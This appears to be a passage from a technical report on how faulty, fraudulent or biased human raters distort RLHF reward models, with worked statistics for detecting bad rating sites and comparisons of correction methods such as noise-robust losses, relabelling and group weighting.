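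The equations make such errors worse. Suppose ten raters judge the same comparisons. On half of these, the only issue is whether to reward flattery. Six raters come from one site and always prefer the flattering response, while the other four always prefer the honest one. On the remaining comparisons, each rater is right 90% of the time.

The majority vote in step 1 selects flattery as the right answer. In step 2, the six faulty raters therefore appear to be right about 95% of the time and the four careful ones about 45%. Step 3 gives odds of roughly 100 million to one in favour of the flattering response. Because the careful raters score below 50%, their votes for honesty count slightly in favour of flattery. More comparisons from the same ten people would make these estimates more precise without correcting them.

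For this to happen, the faulty site needs a majority only on the comparisons where its error matters. A site that specialises in one language may well have that majority.

### When the suspect is a site

Different sites usually do different work. Raters who judge medical answers may agree with experts less often than those who judge recipes, even if both groups are equally careful. To compare sites fairly, a buyer mixes the same comparisons into the normal work at every site and assigns them to raters at random.

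Suppose raters at a good site agree with experts on 75% of these shared comparisons, and raters at a bad site on 65%. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each site must judge about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.75 − 0.65)² ≈ 325 independent items.

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. Detecting a five-point gap, 75% against 70%, would take about 1,250 items per site.

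Judgements from the same person are not independent, because a careless rater is likely to be careless on many items. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses a standard correction for this called the design effect. If each rater judges m items and the correlation between a rater's judgements is ρ, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Nobody has measured this correlation for raters of language models, so the table uses an assumed value of 0.1.

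| Shared items per rater | Design effect | Judgements needed per site | Raters needed per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 325 | 325 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 455 | 91 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 943 | 48 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 3,543 | 36 |

With this correlation, at least 33 raters are needed, however many items each one rates. At an office with fewer, extra items give more information about the individual raters but can't show that the site's management is at fault.

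Testing many sites also produces false alarms. If a buyer tests ten honest sites at the 5% level, the chance of flagging at least one is 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. For ten sites, this raises the number of independent items needed per site from 325 to about 550.

Organisers of clinical trials have more experience with this problem. In central statistical monitoring, they compare data from all the hospitals in a trial to find hospitals with unusual data. US and European medicines regulators recommend the practice, according to the review *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management*.

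de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, tried it on an old stroke-prevention trial with 60 centres. One centre had enrolled 438 patients, most of whom never received the trial drugs. Without telling the analyst which centre it was, the team ran 838 tests on each centre's data and combined the results into one score. They used models that allow for ordinary differences between centres.

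Five centres stood out at the 5% level, though about three would be expected to by chance if all sixty were honest. After a Bonferroni correction for 60 tests, only the top two remained. The top-ranked centre was honest but had older and sicker patients than the rest, and the second was fraudulent. Telling them apart required a closer look at the patients.

The fraudulent centre first crossed the 5% threshold in May 1991, with a quarter of its data in. The trial's staff assessed it in June 1992. With the correction, it would not have crossed the threshold even in February 1992, with half its data in. A buyer of feedback faces the same trade-off between speed and certainty. It can use a loose threshold to decide which sites to inspect and a strict one to decide which to suspend. *Risk-proportionate clinical trial monitoring* suggests fixing such thresholds in advance. A later section covers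 retraining without the site, which measures how its data affected the model.

The test used finished, cleaned data, which may have made the fraud easier to find. Most of the researchers worked for CluePoints, a company that sells this kind of monitoring. The researchers warn that the method may fail when more than 20% of the data is faulty, because that data then shifts the norm.

One of the clearest signs of fraud was that the patients' measurements varied too little. In simulations, de Viron and colleagues found that continuous measurements make faulty sites easier to detect than categories do. An A-or-B label has only two categories, so a company has a much better chance of finding a faulty site if it also keeps raters' response times and graded answers.

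### Errors that sites have in common

To find errors that every site shares, the buyer needs experts to re-rate a random sample without seeing the original labels. Estimating the error rate this way is affordable for the pool as a whole. If experts overturn 10% of 400 randomly chosen labels, they would probably overturn between 7% and 13% of the whole pool.

Experts also disagree with each other. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reports only low to moderate agreement among the experts who devised the rating scheme. A buyer should therefore have two experts judge some of the same comparisons. If the two disagree on 20% of them, an expert overturning 20% of a site's labels doesn't show that the site's raters are worse than experts.

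Working conditions may also cause a shared error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under sustained strain, such as from reading many prompts about abuse or suicide, come to prefer responses that comfort and validate straight away. If this shifts 20% of the judgements by 15 percentage points, the pooled labels move by 3 points. Measuring agreement between raters would not reveal the shift if they all work under the same strain.

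So far this is a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, and the paper has no results on raters. Its audit looks for traces in ordinary records:

- the share of distressing prompts a rater has seen recently
- the length of work sessions and the gaps between judgements
- sudden changes in preferences after a vendor changes its policy or instructions

The hypothesis gains support if preferences drift along with these measures after the analyst controls for prompt topic, model version and changes to the instructions. Stable preferences would count against it.

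The researchers also plan a pilot study in which three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model, would each answer 200 prompts five times. Software would measure how quickly and strongly the answers offer comfort. The pilot would test whether these measurements are reliable, but it couldn't show that strained raters caused any differences in the answers. A company with its own raters could test the cause more directly by randomising when each rater sees distressing prompts and having them repeat some neutral comparisons before and after.

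### How many flagged raters are cheats

When few raters cheat, even a good test can flag more honest raters than cheats. Suppose 5% of 10,000 raters cheat, and a test catches 90% of cheats and clears 95% of honest raters. It flags 450 of the 500 cheats and 475 of the 9,500 honest raters, so only 49% of the flagged raters are cheats.

The figure changes with the group. In the earlier example of this pool, half of the 500 cheats claimed to speak a language that earns extra pay, and so did 750 honest raters.

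| Group | Cheats flagged | Honest raters flagged | Share of flagged raters who cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| Raters who claim the language | 225 | 38 | 86% |
| Everyone else | 225 | 437 | 34% |

A flag should therefore lead to a second check. If that check is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, it will flag 405 of the remaining cheats and only about 24 honest raters, so 94% of those who fail both will be cheats. However, 95 of the 500 cheats will escape. If both checks measure agreement with other raters, their mistakes will be related, because an honest rater with unusual preferences will fail both for the same reason.

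### Honest minorities

The main objection to agreement-based filters is that they can remove careful raters whose preferences differ from most others', and *NUTMEG* warns that minority groups are most at risk. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research showing that disagreement persists as researchers collect more ratings, which would not happen if it were only noise.

A low average error rate can hide this. Suppose a tenth of the honest raters belong to a minority, and a test wrongly flags 30% of them but only 2.2% of the other honest raters. The test clears 95% of honest raters, as in the example above, but 60% of those it wrongly flags come from the minority.

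Agreement rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these people from careless raters. Suppose a typical careful rater matches the majority on 80% of comparisons. A rater with minority views on religion also matches it 80% of the time on other topics, but only 20% of the time on religion, which comes up in 30% of comparisons. This rater's overall agreement is 62%. A rater who shares the majority's views but clicks at random on 60% of comparisons also scores 62%.

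The careless rater disagrees with the other raters on every topic, while the minority rater disagrees mostly about religion. Repeating comparisons also separates the two. If careful raters repeat 90% of their choices, the minority rater will too, but the careless one will repeat only 66%. This test misses consistent faults, and it can make a careful rater look careless if most of the comparisons are near-ties.

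Factual questions can expose some consistent errors. In the antibiotics example, a buyer can ask the rater separately whether each response contains a false claim and which response they prefer. A wrong answer to the factual question reveals an error. If the rater answers it correctly and still prefers the false response, the buyer has to decide whether the instructions put accuracy before tone. This helps little with taste, humour or religion, where there may be no fact to check.

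Raters can also give reasons for their choices. A reason such as "Response A ignores the question" can be checked against the response, while "I find A disrespectful" may reveal a difference in values. *NUTMEG* describes earlier work that used explanations to separate errors from valid disagreement, but only for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Written reasons take time, favour people who write fluently, and are easy to produce with a chatbot.

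Another approach is to judge raters against people like themselves. *NUTMEG* includes raters' backgrounds in its reliability model to remove noise while keeping differences between groups. This depends on raters being who they claim to be, and someone using a rented account may not have the background listed on it. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups raters by how they answer, so it doesn't rely on claimed identities. But it would also group 40 accounts run by one person, as if they were separate raters who agreed.

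The order of the checks therefore affects minorities as well as cost. A buyer who removes duplicate accounts first can put more trust in any remaining agreement within a group. If the group's members then pass gold questions, make the same choices when asked again and get the facts right, the buyer has good reason to keep their comparisons, however unusual. An attacker who carefully imitates an honest minority could pass the same tests, a problem discussed in a later section.

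## Training a reward model on faulty comparisons

No set of checks removes every faulty comparison, so some end up in the reward model's training data. Their effect on its scores depends on how many there are, whether they favour one kind of response, and how strongly careful raters prefer the better response.

### What each kind of error does to the scores

Suppose careful raters usually choose response A over response B, but some of the comparisons come from faulty raters. The pooled labels then favour A at the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by each group's share of the comparisons. With enough comparisons, and if it can assign any score to each response, a Bradley-Terry reward model sets the score difference between A and B to the log-odds of that pooled rate. It therefore reproduces the error without amplifying or reducing it. If faulty labels lower the rate from 70% to 63%,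 the reward model predicts 63%.

| What the faulty raters do | Share of all labels favouring A | When the pool comes to prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| Click at random | (1 − s)p + s/2 | Never |
| Choose the response they think is worse | (1 − s)p + s(1 − p) | s above 50% |
| Always choose B | (1 − s)p | s above 1 − 1/(2p) |

With random clicking, A's lead over an even split is (1 − s)(p − 1/2), so the lead shrinks but A stays ahead. Raters who always choose B add nothing to A's votes, so B overtakes A once (1 − s)p falls below 1/2. Solving for s gives the threshold in the last row, which depends heavily on how close the two responses were.

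| Careful raters who prefer A | Share of always-B labels that reverses the preference |
|---|---|
| 52% | 3.8% |
| 55% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 16.7% |
| 70% | 28.6% |
| 90% | 44.4% |

Faulty raters with a milder bias must supply more labels to reverse the preference. If they choose A with probability b instead of never, the preference reverses once s exceeds (p − 1/2)/(p − b). In the near-tie, raters who choose A 40% of the time would have to supply more than 16.7% of the labels.

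### One faulty site in ten

In the ten-site example, s is 10%. The table gives the share of labels favouring A, followed by the score difference the reward model learns.

| The faulty site | Clear case | Near-tie |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70%, 0.847 | 52%, 0.080 |
| Clicks at random | 68%, 0.754 | 51.8%, 0.072 |
| Always chooses B | 63%, 0.532 | 46.8%, −0.128 |

In the clear case, the reward model still scores the correction above the flattering answer. The random site reduces the difference between the two scores by 11%, and the always-B site reduces it by 37%. These reductions matter later because optimisation responds to the size of the difference as well as its sign.

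In the near-tie, the always-B site reverses the preference with almost the same number of wrong labels as the random site. Half of the random site's clicks differ from what a careful rater would have chosen, which makes 5% of all labels wrong, compared with 5.2% for the always-B site. A buyer who knew only the error rate would expect the two sites to do about equal harm.

### A small site with a majority in one subject

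Suppose questions about medicines make up 5% of the pool, and the always-B site supplies 60% of their labels. The site's labels on medicines are then 3% of the pool, but they reduce the share of medicine labels that favour the correction in the clear case to 28%. The score difference falls from 0.847 to −0.944, so the reward model now scores the false answer above the true one, and by a wider margin than the true answer would have had with careful raters alone. If the site had clicked at random instead, the difference would have been 0.323.

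The figure of −0.944 assumes that the reward model learns about medicines only from comparisons about medicines. Real reward models apply some of what they learn about one subject to others, so careful labels on other subjects might weaken the reversal. The faulty labels could also distort the model's scores on those subjects.

The next table shows how the chance that most labels favour B changes as the same sites supply more comparisons. It covers the near-tie, with a tenth of the labels coming from the faulty site.

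| Comparisons collected | All sites careful | One site clicks at random | One site always chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 36% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 13% | 98% |
| 10,000 | Under 0.01% | About 0.02% | Almost 100% |

When some annotators click at random, a reward model needs more comparisons to learn the right answer. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help when annotators share a bias, because it only increases confidence in the wrong answer.

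The usual test of a reward model can hide this failure. Teams hold back some comparisons from training and count how often the model scores the chosen response higher. If the held-back labels on medicines come from the same sites, the model that prefers the false answer agrees with 72% of them. A model trained and tested on careful labels would agree with 70% of its held-back labels, so the faulty site appears to improve accuracy.

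Test labels from careful raters would expose the reversal, because the model would agree with only 30% of them on that subject. But its accuracy over the whole pool would fall by only two percentage points, because the subject makes up 5% of the data. A buyer should therefore get test labels from a source that did not supply the training data, and report accuracy separately for each language and subject.

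### Experiments with flipped labels

Researchers usually simulate faulty raters by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in randomly selected pairs. A random click differs from a careful choice only half the time, so flipping a fraction ε of the labels is equivalent to having a fraction 2ε of the raters click at random. If one site in ten supplies random labels, that corresponds to flipping 5% of all labels. Flipping 30% of labels is like having 60% of raters click at random.

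Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Their predicted probabilities moved towards 50% instead of reversing. This matches the formula for random errors, in which flipping 30% of labels turns a 70% preference into 58%.

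These accuracy figures overstate how robust the models are. A reward model gets full credit for scoring the better response higher, however small the difference. Random guessing also gets half the comparisons right, so if a model's best accuracy were 70%, guessing would retain 71% of that accuracy. A model that retained 79% would be right only 55% of the time.

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how wrong labels affect a language model trained on them. They sampled pairs of responses from T5-Large, a small model with 770 million parameters, and labeled the better response in each pair using a larger reward model, whose labels they treated as correct. They then made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong, trained T5-Large on them with DPO, and used the larger reward model to measure how often the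 trained model beat the original.

When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of error lowered the trained model's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points, though even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained model still beat the original more than half the time. The drop may be steeper at high error rates because randomly flipping a fraction ε of labels multiplies the preferred response's lead over an even split by 1 − 2ε. Going from 10% to 20% flips cuts the lead from 80% to 60% of its error-free size, a loss of a quarter, while going from 35% to 45% cuts it from 30% to 10%, a loss of two-thirds.

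### Do all types of error do equal harm?

Gao and colleagues compared three types of error at equal rates and found no significant difference in the harm they did. They concluded that the error rate decides the outcome, not the type. That would be good news for buyers, who could count wrong labels without asking where they came from. But all three types lacked a shared direction:

- Random flips hit every pair with the same probability.
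- "Stochastic" errors become more likely as the two responses get closer in quality.
- "Gaussian" errors come from adding random amounts to both responses' scores, drawn from the same distribution.

None of these favors flattering, long or confident responses. In the near-tie above, two sites with almost equal error rates push the score difference to opposite sides of zero, so the 2024 result can't extend to errors that share a direction. The test also couldn't reveal bias in the larger reward model. That model learned from human comparisons, and the experiment treated its judgments as correct, including any bias it had picked up from those comparisons.

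Later theory shows which preferences a model can still learn despite random errors. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, represent each example as a point in a high-dimensional space, as a language model does internally. If examples with opposite preferences form two tight groups that lie far apart, a model can tolerate flip rates close to 50% given enough data. If the groups overlap, the data needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate. By that formula, a 5% flip rate requires 23% more data than no flips, a 20% rate requires 2.8 times as much, and a 40% rate requires 25 times as much.

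They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, with flip rates from 0% to 50%. One dataset concerned the desire to remove safety precautions, and the other a willingness to make "acausal trades", which are deals between agents who never communicate. The model separated the two sides of the acausal-trade data much more widely than those of the safety data, and its accuracy on acausal trades held up to higher flip rates. Its accuracy on the safety data soon began to fall steadily as the flip rate rose. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions separated the two sides of each dataset better and was less affected by errors.

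Before training, a buyer can check how far apart the chosen model places preferred and rejected responses on each subject. Subjects where the gap is small need the most careful labels.

Im and Li expect their result to hold when error rates vary between comparisons, with the average rate replacing the single rate. That may be reasonable for average accuracy, but accuracy in one subject could be worse if the high error rates all fall there, as they do in the medicine example. Im and Li also expect the risk to rise if the errors are arranged in the worst possible way rather than at random.

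### Correcting for random flips

Several remedies work at this stage, without removing raters first. Each one rests on an assumption about the errors.

| Remedy | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | Treats every label as slightly uncertain | Every label is equally likely to be wrong |
| Correction for flips | Undoes the effect of a given flip rate | Errors hit both responses equally, at a known rate below 50% |
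| Reliability weighting | Makes unreliable raters count for less | The reliability estimates are right |
| Relabelling | Reverses or rechecks labels that the reward model contradicts | The reward model is right about most of them |
| Discarding inconsistent labels | Leaves out labels that conflict with those on similar examples | Correct labels are the more consistent ones |

Label smoothing splits each label between the two responses, for example 95% for the chosen one and 5% for the other. Many datasets contain only one label per pair, so ordinary training can always improve its fit by pushing the two scores further apart. With 5% smoothing, the fit to such a pair is best at a score difference of 2.94, which corresponds to a 95% preference. This prevents overconfidence but doesn't correct the shift that faulty labels cause in the average preference. If a site that labels at random has lowered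 a 70% preference to 68%, smoothing lowers it further, to 66.2%.

A true correction moves the preference the other way. If q is the rate at which the pooled labels favour A, the rate without flips was

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

For the random site, q is 68% and ε is 5%, so p = 0.63/0.90 = 70%, and the correction brings the score difference from 0.754 back to 0.847. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) built a correction of this kind into DPO. They proved an upper bound on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one. The bound grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), so correcting the average does not restore the information that the flips destroyed.

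Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive the same correction for score differences and turn it into a loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. If Δ (capital delta) is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the loss is

−log[(e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1)], where a = ε/(1 − ε)

When ε is zero, this is the ordinary loss. A larger ε weakens the effect of labels that strongly contradict what the model has learned. For example, if the model scores the rejected response 4 points higher than the chosen one and ε is 20%, the label's effect on the scores is about a twentieth of what it would be under the ordinary loss.

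Wang and colleagues tested each reward model by using it to pick the best of 20 responses, then used GPT-5 to judge whether the pick beat the language model's default answer. The table gives the win rate with the original labels and, after the arrow, with another 40% of the labels flipped. HH is a set of conversations with an assistant, and TL;DR is a set of summaries.

| Language model and dataset | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Corrected loss |
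|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH | 80.0% → 69.7% | 80.7% → 70.1% | 81.4% → 72.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | 79.4% → 69.1% | 80.8% → 69.9% | 82.8% → 77.5% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH | 63.4% → 43.9% | 64.2% → 46.2% | 67.6% → 58.2% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | 81.3% → 63.3% | 80.4% → 66.4% | 81.5% → 71.6% |

The corrected loss did best in every row, while smoothing made little difference. On HH with 40% flips, the answers picked by Qwen's ordinary reward model lost to the default answer more often than they won. The correction also helped models trained directly on comparisons. With 40% flips on HH, Llama's win rate was 69.8% with ordinary DPO, 84.4% with the loss from Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, and 85.6% with the new one.

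### Why the correction can't remove a shared bias

Wang and colleagues name social bias as one cause of faulty labels, but their formula gives both responses the same chance of losing a vote by mistake. Subtracting 1/2 from both sides shows what follows from this:

p − 1/2 = (q − 1/2) / (1 − 2ε)

The correction moves every preference further from 50%, whichever side it is on. In the near-tie with the always-B site, q is 46.8%. Correcting for 5% flips lowers it to 46.4% and moves the score difference from −0.128 to −0.142, so the corrected reward model scores the wrong response higher by a slightly larger margin.

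To undo the always-B site's effect, a buyer would instead divide 46.8% by 0.9, which gives the original 52%. The buyer would need to know which response the site favours and what share of the labels on that subject it supplied. A buyer who knew this could simply leave out the site's labels.

Setting the flip rate too high causes a different problem, because the correction then removes real disagreement from the scores as if it were noise. Nobody knows the true rate, so Wang and colleagues tune it. They prove that overestimating it does no harm, but the proof assumes that all careful raters agree on which response is better. In the clear case, 30% of careful raters prefer B. If random clicking has produced 5% flips but the buyer sets the rate to 20%, the correction turns a true 70% preference into 80%. At a setting of 40%, it would treat any response that wins more than 60% of labels as the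 unanimous choice.

Assuming that careful raters always agree also makes biased sites look less dangerous. Under that assumption, a site that always chose B would have to supply half the labels to reverse a preference for A. The threshold falls to 3.8% in the near-tie only because careful raters are nearly evenly split.

### Weighting raters by reliability

A buyer with estimates of each rater's or site's reliability can do better than assume one flip rate for everyone. Suppose one of ten sites clicks at random on part of its work. The table shows how useful the pool is for settling near-ties, as a percentage of the usefulness of ten fully careful sites. In the weighted column, the buyer multiplies that site's comparisons by the share it judges carefully.

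| Share of the site's work clicked at random | Keep at full weight | Keep at reduced weight | Drop the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.0% | 96.4% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 90.3% | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| 100% | 81.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

If the site clicks at random on less than about half of its work, keeping its data at full weight is better than dropping it. Reducing the weight gains little when the site is mostly careful, so a buyer with only rough estimates of how often it clicks at random loses little by leaving the weights equal. Data from a site that clicks at random on everything is worse than no data from that site.

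Reducing a biased site's weight can also limit its effect. In the near-tie, cutting the always-B site's weight below 0.36 restores the preference for A. But the buyer has to know which site is biased. Estimates based on agreement between raters would favour the biased site wherever it holds the majority, as the previous section showed.

Huang and colleagues weight comparisons as well as raters. After estimating which response is better, they multiply each comparison's effect on training by a number that rises with agreement among reliable raters. In the simplest version of their formula, with five equally reliable raters, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88, a 4–1 vote 0.64 and a 3–2 vote 0.51. A 3–2 vote therefore counts for more than half as much as a unanimous one.

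In the MultiPref experiment described earlier, most of the improvement came from the re-estimated labels, which alone produced about 1.9 of the 2.75 percentage points gained in win rate. Weighting the comparisons added the rest. The re-estimation also classed 29% of comparisons as ties, up from 12%, and the researchers left these out of training. Removing near-ties leaves fewer comparisons in which a small bias can reverse a preference. It also removes subjects on which honest raters are evenly split.

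Gao and colleagues also tried removing pairs with weak preferences. This helped against stochastic and Gaussian errors, which concentrate on close pairs, even though a threshold of 80% confidence discarded more than half the data. It did not help against random flips, because those were just as common among the remaining pairs. They calculated confidence using the reward model that defined the true preferences, and buyers of human feedback don't have access to such a model.

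### Relabelling and discarding suspect pairs

A reward model can also help to find errors in its own training data. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, started with comparisons labelled by GPT-4o, a chatbot, and then improved them in rounds:

1. Train a reward model on the current labels.
2. For each pair, subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen one's.
3. Keep the labels with large positive differences. Reverse those with the most negative differences, and send the next most doubtful pairs to people.
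4. Train a new reward model on the trusted labels, counting each human label several times, and repeat.

On HH conversations, GPT-4o's labels matched human preferences 74.7% of the time. The procedure raised this to 89.6% with people labeling only 6% of the data. On TL;DR, it raised agreement from 78.8% to 88.0% with people labeling 7%. Using the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs raised agreement much less.

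This experiment is especially relevant to raters who secretly use chatbots, because a chatbot's mistakes are likely to lean in the same direction. Accuracy reached 87.7% with the human labels, but in a test without them, five rounds of retraining on HH raised it only from 75.0% to 75.7%. A reward model trained on one source's labels can find labels that don't fit the source's general pattern, but that source provides no independent evidence that the pattern is wrong.

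Xu and colleagues assume that the first labels are right on easy pairs. They check this by asking people about a sample, under 0.1% of the data, from the pairs on which the reward model and the labels agree most strongly. That check might catch a bias across the whole pool, but it could easily miss one confined to a single subject unless the buyer samples each subject separately.

Pan and colleagues discard suspect labels instead of reversing them. Their method, SelectiveRM, compares each label with the reward model's predictions for examples of similar meaning. It leaves the worst matches out of training, removing a fixed share of the data that ideally equals the error rate. They flipped labels in three rating datasets and measured how far the predictions were from the unflipped test labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the average squared error was 0.089 with ordinary training and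 0.057 with SelectiveRM. When they used the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B, its score on the safety test HarmBench rose only from 0.727 to 0.745.

They acknowledge that the method may fail when errors show the same consistent patterns as correct labels. The medicine example is such a case because the always-B site supplies 60% of the labels, so the votes for the correction look inconsistent. If the method discarded 28% of the labels in that subject, it could remove every vote for the true answer. Automatic reversal could turn all those votes into votes for the false answer.

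New judgements can fix the errors on this subject, but how many are needed depends on how the buyer uses them. Suppose the pool has 1,000 comparisons like the clear case, 280 of which favour the correction, and new, careful raters choose the correction 70% of the time.

| Repair | Careful judgements needed before most labels favour A |
|---|---|
| Add new comparisons to the pool | About 1,100 |
| Add new comparisons, each counted four times | About 275 |
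| Relabel randomly chosen comparisons | About 525 |
| Relabel the faulty site's comparisons | About 315 |
| Drop the faulty site's comparisons | None |

Dropping the site immediately restores the 70% preference but leaves only 400 comparisons on the subject. Relabelling all 600 of the site's comparisons would also restore the preference and would keep all 1,000.

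## Choosing how much each group counts

Besides trying to make labels more accurate, a buyer has to decide how much each annotator group should count, because the raters are rarely representative of the people who will use the model. Group weights can correct an unbalanced pool, but giving a group more weight increases the influence of its errors as well as its honest preferences.

| Rule | What sets a group's share of training | Main argument for it | What happens to a faulty group's errors |
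|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling by volume | How many comparisons it supplies | Every comparison counts fully | They count in proportion to the group's size |
| Equal weight per group | How many groups there are | Large groups can't drown out small ones | They grow if the group is small |
| Population weights | Its share of the intended users | The pool resembles the people the model serves | They grow if the group has too few raters |
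| Worst-group training | How badly the model currently fits it | It protects the group that the model serves worst | They may dominate training, whatever the group's size |

By default, pooling feedback gives the most influence to whoever produces the most comparisons. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, divide each rater's weight by the number of comparisons that rater supplied, so that everyone counts equally. This limits the damage from one account that clicks through thousands of comparisons, but a person with 40 accounts still counts 40 times.

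Giving each group equal weight makes the result depend on how the buyer draws the groups. If the buyer splits Spanish speakers into those in Spain and those in Mexico, Spanish speakers count twice.

### Why not simply pool everyone?

Averaging can erase the preferences of honest people. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters in three groups, who preferred concise, detailed or technical responses. A single reward model trained on all the comparisons agreed with one group 56% of the time and with the other two only 41% and 40%, below the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers clustered raters by the responses they preferred and trained a separate reward model for each cluster, agreement rose to 64%, 69% and 73%.

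The paper calls the best-served group the majority, but all three groups had 20 raters. The losses therefore came from conflicting preferences, not from differences in group size.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, found a similar but milder effect in people's ratings of four coffees. They compared a method that learns one mix of coffees for everyone with their own method, which can serve different mixes to different groups. On average, the worst-served group's best fixed mix would have given it 1.28 times the satisfaction it got from the shared mix, and 1.08 times what it got under the tailored ones.

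Group weights alone can't satisfy everyone. If half of users want only A and half want only B, any single policy satisfies users half the time on average, whatever weight each group gets. Tailoring responses to each group satisfies everyone, but the system has to know which group a user belongs to.

If the groups don't overlap, tailoring also keeps one group's faulty labels from affecting the others, although that group's own members then get the full effect of its errors. Tailoring to a small group also takes a lot of data. By Brodkey and colleagues' formula, learning the preferences of a group that makes up 2% of raters takes about 50 times as many comparisons in total as learning those of the whole population equally well.

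Weights also can't recover a preference that the comparisons never tested. If neither response reflects what a group wants, counting the group's comparisons six times won't help. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that standard methods struggled to learn whether raters held traditional or secular values, even from PRISM, because the responses raters chose between were too similar.

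Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose giving opinions influence in proportion to how many raters hold them. Their method uses the raters' comparisons to infer what share of raters could hold each opinion, so it doesn't rely on the identities that raters claim. Proportional influence suits matters of taste better than fact. In the antibiotics example, the model could sometimes give the false answer because some raters like it.

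### Weighting to match a population

Sana and colleagues tested population weights on PRISM's 1,394 raters. They used sortition, the kind of lottery that selects citizens' assemblies, to match US adults on seven traits, including age, education and religion. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO in several ways and had GPT-5.2 compare the models' answers to 3,000 questions, based on 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults helped write.

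| Training data | Comparisons | Win rate against the unweighted pool |
|---|---|---|
| All raters, weighted by their chance of selection for a representative panel | 57,750 | 52.0% |
| One representative panel of 145 raters | 5,737 | 61.8% |

The panel's large lead is puzzling because both methods aim at the same population. The researchers prove that the weighted objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery might have drawn. The panel model saw each comparison about 20 times, while the full-pool model saw each one twice, but the panel model still came first when the researchers trained it for fewer steps. They drew only one panel for the main test, so its raters may have been unusually helpful by chance.

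The two-point gain from weighting also has two possible causes, because the weighted run first gave every rater's comparisons the same total weight and then applied the population weights. In the unweighted run, prolific raters counted for more. The experiment included no group with deliberately faulty labels, so it didn't test how population weights behave when a small group contains many bogus raters.

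Suppose a group supplies 2% of 10,000 comparisons but makes up 12% of the intended users. To match the users, the buyer weights each of the group's 200 comparisons by 6 and each of the other 9,800 by about 0.9. If bogus raters supply a third of the group's comparisons, their share of the training signal rises from 0.67% to 4%.

This happens because the bogus raters cluster in one group. If 5% of the raters in every group were bogus, they would supply 5% of the signal however the groups were weighted. But Pew found that bogus survey respondents often cluster among people who claim particular identities, and population weights increase the influence of any group that has too few raters for its share of the population.

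Weighting also reduces precision. Kish's formula, from survey statistics, gives the number of equally weighted comparisons that would be as informative about the overall average:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 10,000² / (200 × 6² + 9,800 × 0.898²), or about 6,600, so the buyer loses about a third of the sample's value for estimating the average. The group still has only 200 comparisons, and weighting them adds no information about what its members prefer.

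The next table applies three of the rules to this group. It assumes that honest raters in every group choose A 52% of the time, as in the near-tie, and that the bogus raters always choose B. For equal weights, it also assumes four other groups of equal size.

| Rule | Group's share of the signal | Bogus raters' share | Weighted labels favouring A | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling by volume | 2% | 0.67% | 51.7% | 10,000 |
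| Population weights | 12% | 4% | 49.9% | 6,600 |
| Equal weight per group | 20% | 6.7% | 48.5% | 3,800 |

Both weighting rules reverse the preference. Only 67 comparisons in 10,000 are bogus, so a buyer who checked the unweighted pool would have little reason to worry.

### Training on the worst-served group

Worst-group training needs no population figures. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adapt it to DPO. Their method is unrelated to group relative policy optimisation, a common training algorithm with the same initials. It repeats four steps:

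1. Draw a comparison and measure its loss, which is high when the model gives the rater's choice a low probability.
2. Multiply the weight of that rater's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, after adjusting for the group's size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Update the model, multiplying the comparison's effect by its group's new weight.

The researchers tried this on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using Gemma-2B, a small open model. Training with group weights produced lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country than the same training without them. The weights rose for the two countries the model fitted worst at the start.

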